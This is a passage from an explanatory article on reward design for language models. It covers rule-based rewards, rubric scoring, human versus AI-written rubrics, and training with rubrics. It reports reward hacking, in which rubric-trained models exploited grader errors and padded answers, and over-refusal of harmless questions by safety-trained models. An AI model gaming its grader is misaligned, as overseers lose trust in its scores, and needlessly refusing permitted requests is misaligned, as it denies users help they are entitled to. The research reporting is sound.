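| Human safety feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 91.1 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 94.4 |

The paper emphasises the gap between 97.1 and the human feedback model's 91.7. But the model with no safety training scored 95.8, and with standard errors of about 0.7 and 0.8, its difference from 97.1 could be due to chance. It beat the human feedback model because the combined score penalises a needless refusal as much as a dangerous answer.

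The evidence for the rules is stronger on a harder test of 790 unsafe prompts from real chats. The helpfulness-only model responded safely 69% of the time, the model with rule-based rewards 96%, and the model trained with human feedback almost 100%. On a separate set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the helpfulness-only model and the model with rule-based rewards each answered 99.5%, while the model trained with human feedback answered 95.5%. The rules therefore made the model much safer with few extra refusals. Human feedback made it slightly safer still, but also made it refuse more harmless questions.

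This comparison doesn't show that people judge worse than the grader. The first model trained on the human data refused every harmless request in the evaluation. For two thirds of the harmless prompts, the data had no refusals marked as bad, so the reward model hadn't learned that refusing them was wrong. The researchers added such refusals by hand before training the model in the table. Better-designed data collection might have narrowed the gap further. Annotators also followed detailed instructions when rating responses from 1 to 7, so their ratings weren't just vague preferences.

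People still have to choose priorities when the weights are fitted automatically. Mu and colleagues had to decide which responses should rank higher and how many prompts of each type to include. Changing the ratio of dangerous to harmless prompts shifted the balance between safety and needless refusals. When they set the weights by hand instead, the model generally refused more harmless requests.

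### A rubric for the chicken question

The rules for Sparrow apply to every conversation. A rubric, by contrast, usually lists requirements for one particular prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula for turning it into a reward:

score = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

For the chicken question, a food safety expert might write the five items below. Suppose B's friendly detail includes storage tips and signs of spoilage.

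| Item | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a storage time of three to four days | 4 | Yes | No |
| Contains no advice that could make someone ill | 3 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to store the chicken | 1 | No | Yes |
| Describes signs that it has gone off | 1 | No | Yes |
| Has a friendly tone | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **0.7** | **0.3** |

A wins, and the record shows that it won on accuracy and safety despite its lack of detail. Annotators can also use the expert's knowledge through the rubric. An annotator who doesn't know how long chicken keeps can still judge the first item correctly, because the item contains the answer.

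But the result depends on the weights. If all five items counted equally, B would win by 0.6 to 0.4 with the same answers. As with helpfulness and harmlessness, someone has to choose the weights or make some items mandatory, so that passing other items can't make up for failing them.

Good items are also hard to write. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) wrote criteria for individual prompts in *Omni-Reward*, a test of reward models for text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, and then judged pairs of responses by them. They removed 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators couldn't agree on a winner. For the chicken question, "gives useful information" would be too vague, and "gives the storage time in the first five words" would be too specific. The annotators were three computer science PhD students who had helped design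 the test, so outsiders might write unusable criteria even more often.

### Human-written and AI-written rubrics

Writing a rubric for every prompt takes so much expert time that developers often have an AI model do it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this lowers quality, using 1,147 difficult pairs of responses from existing collections of human preferences. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no items for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists into a rubric of two to ten items. AI judges then picked the better response without a rubric, with one they wrote themselves, or with the human-written one.

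| AI judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The judges were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. Having a judge write more rubrics or revise them made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with two items from a human rubric, compared with 58.0% with its own full list.

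The first column makes overall judgements look worse than they usually are, because the researchers favoured pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, and pairs on which AI judges reasoned badly. This selection explains how some judges did worse than guessing. The gap between the last two columns is harder to dismiss, because both columns cover the same pairs and judges.

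AI-written rubrics often missed what mattered most. One user asked for code that would convert every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the response to admit this. The AI rubric required particular software tools, so the judge preferred a response that falsely claimed to handle every case. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the AI rubrics covered 26% to 54% of the human items, and 54% to 76% of the AI items matched nothing in the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched items hallucinations, but some may be sensible requirements that the people who wrote the human rubrics left out.

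Other results on AI-written rubrics are mixed. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) found that these rubrics can make a judge less accurate. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B scored 57.0% without a rubric and 50.6% with its own. For medical questions, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that AI rubrics lacked the detailed clinical criteria found in human rubrics, but came closer when the model saw human rubrics for similar questions. In *RUBAS* (2026), which covers the safety of AI agents, rubrics from three AI models gave broadly the same scores on 200 examples as a rubric that people had revised, though the revised one was stricter. The scores may be similar because agent safety is easier to put into a list, or because people who revise a rubric keep many of its original items.

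Even with a good rubric, AI judges make mistakes. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the judge noted that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required, but preferred it for its better explanation. In another, the rubric required a real professional quarterback, but the judge chose a response with an invented one because it met four of the five items. Jin and colleagues found that judges were also less accurate when a criterion contradicted the preference they had expressed without it. Accuracy was 26% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 19% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these pairs than on pairs where the criterion matched the initial preference.

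### High scores for worse answers

A rubric's gaps matter more in training than in evaluation, because the model learns whatever raises its score. D, which is correct but long-winded, could meet all five items in the chicken rubric and score 1.0, against 0.7 for A. No item penalises padding, so the model would learn to write like D.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show something like this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used rubrics to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions. An AI grader checked the rubric items during training, and a panel of three stronger models checked them afterwards.

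Some of the improvement came from exploiting the grader's errors. When GPT-4o-mini graded medical answers, the whole panel rejected 39% of the credit it gave for newly met items early in training and 65% later. With a stronger but more expensive grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all wrongly credited cases, the item required two things and the response contained only one, which is a good reason to put a single requirement in each item.

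A stronger grader didn't solve the problem that D illustrates. The panel compared the original model's answers to medical questions with those of the model trained using the stronger grader. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) but much less concise (−2.91), less relevant (−1.10) and less accurate (−0.85).

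The rubrics' content is a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer could mislead or bore the reader. Mahmoud and colleagues note that they haven't shown this imbalance to be the cause, and they trained only one model per setting.

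*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for medical consultations, repeated over several training runs. Rubric training raised coverage of relevant points by 5 percentage points but cut appropriateness by 28, to less than half its original level. Judging without a rubric, one AI judge preferred the original model to the rubric-trained one in about two thirds of pairs, and another preferred it in nearly all.

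Both papers used AI models as judges. Such judges often favour longer answers, so their preference for the shorter originals is still fairly convincing. The papers compare the trained models only with the originals, so they do not show that rubrics are worse for training than overall preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work on training with rubrics, including *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025). A direct test would train one model on rubrics and another on people's overall preferences, using the same prompts, and have people who hadn't seen the rubrics compare the results.

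Developers can include items for faults a response should avoid. In Mahmoud and colleagues' version of the formula, a response earns the weight of such an item if it doesn't have the fault. If the chicken rubric also had an item for unnecessary detail with a weight of 4, A would score 11/14, or 0.79, and D would score 10/14, or 0.71. But this item only covers a fault the developer has already noticed.

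### Combining lists with overall preferences

Some requirements don't fit a simple list. *Beyond Rubrics* notes that judges usually apply every item to every response, which makes it hard to express conditions such as "explain the storage time only if the user asks why". Others are hard to define at all. Mu and colleagues give the example of what makes an essay good. They suggest using rules for faults that are easy to detect, such as slang, and human preferences for qualities like coherence. Their own reward already combined the two, with rules for safety and a reward model for general helpfulness.

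Overall preferences can also help a developer write better rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes training a model to write rubrics for long research reports. The model earns a reward when its rubric gives the report that people preferred a higher score than the one they rejected. Another AI model judges the quality of the rubric. This training ties the rubrics to human choices. However, if annotators preferred A to B, a rubric that asks for a short answer would earn the same reward for matching their choice as one that asks for the correct storage time.
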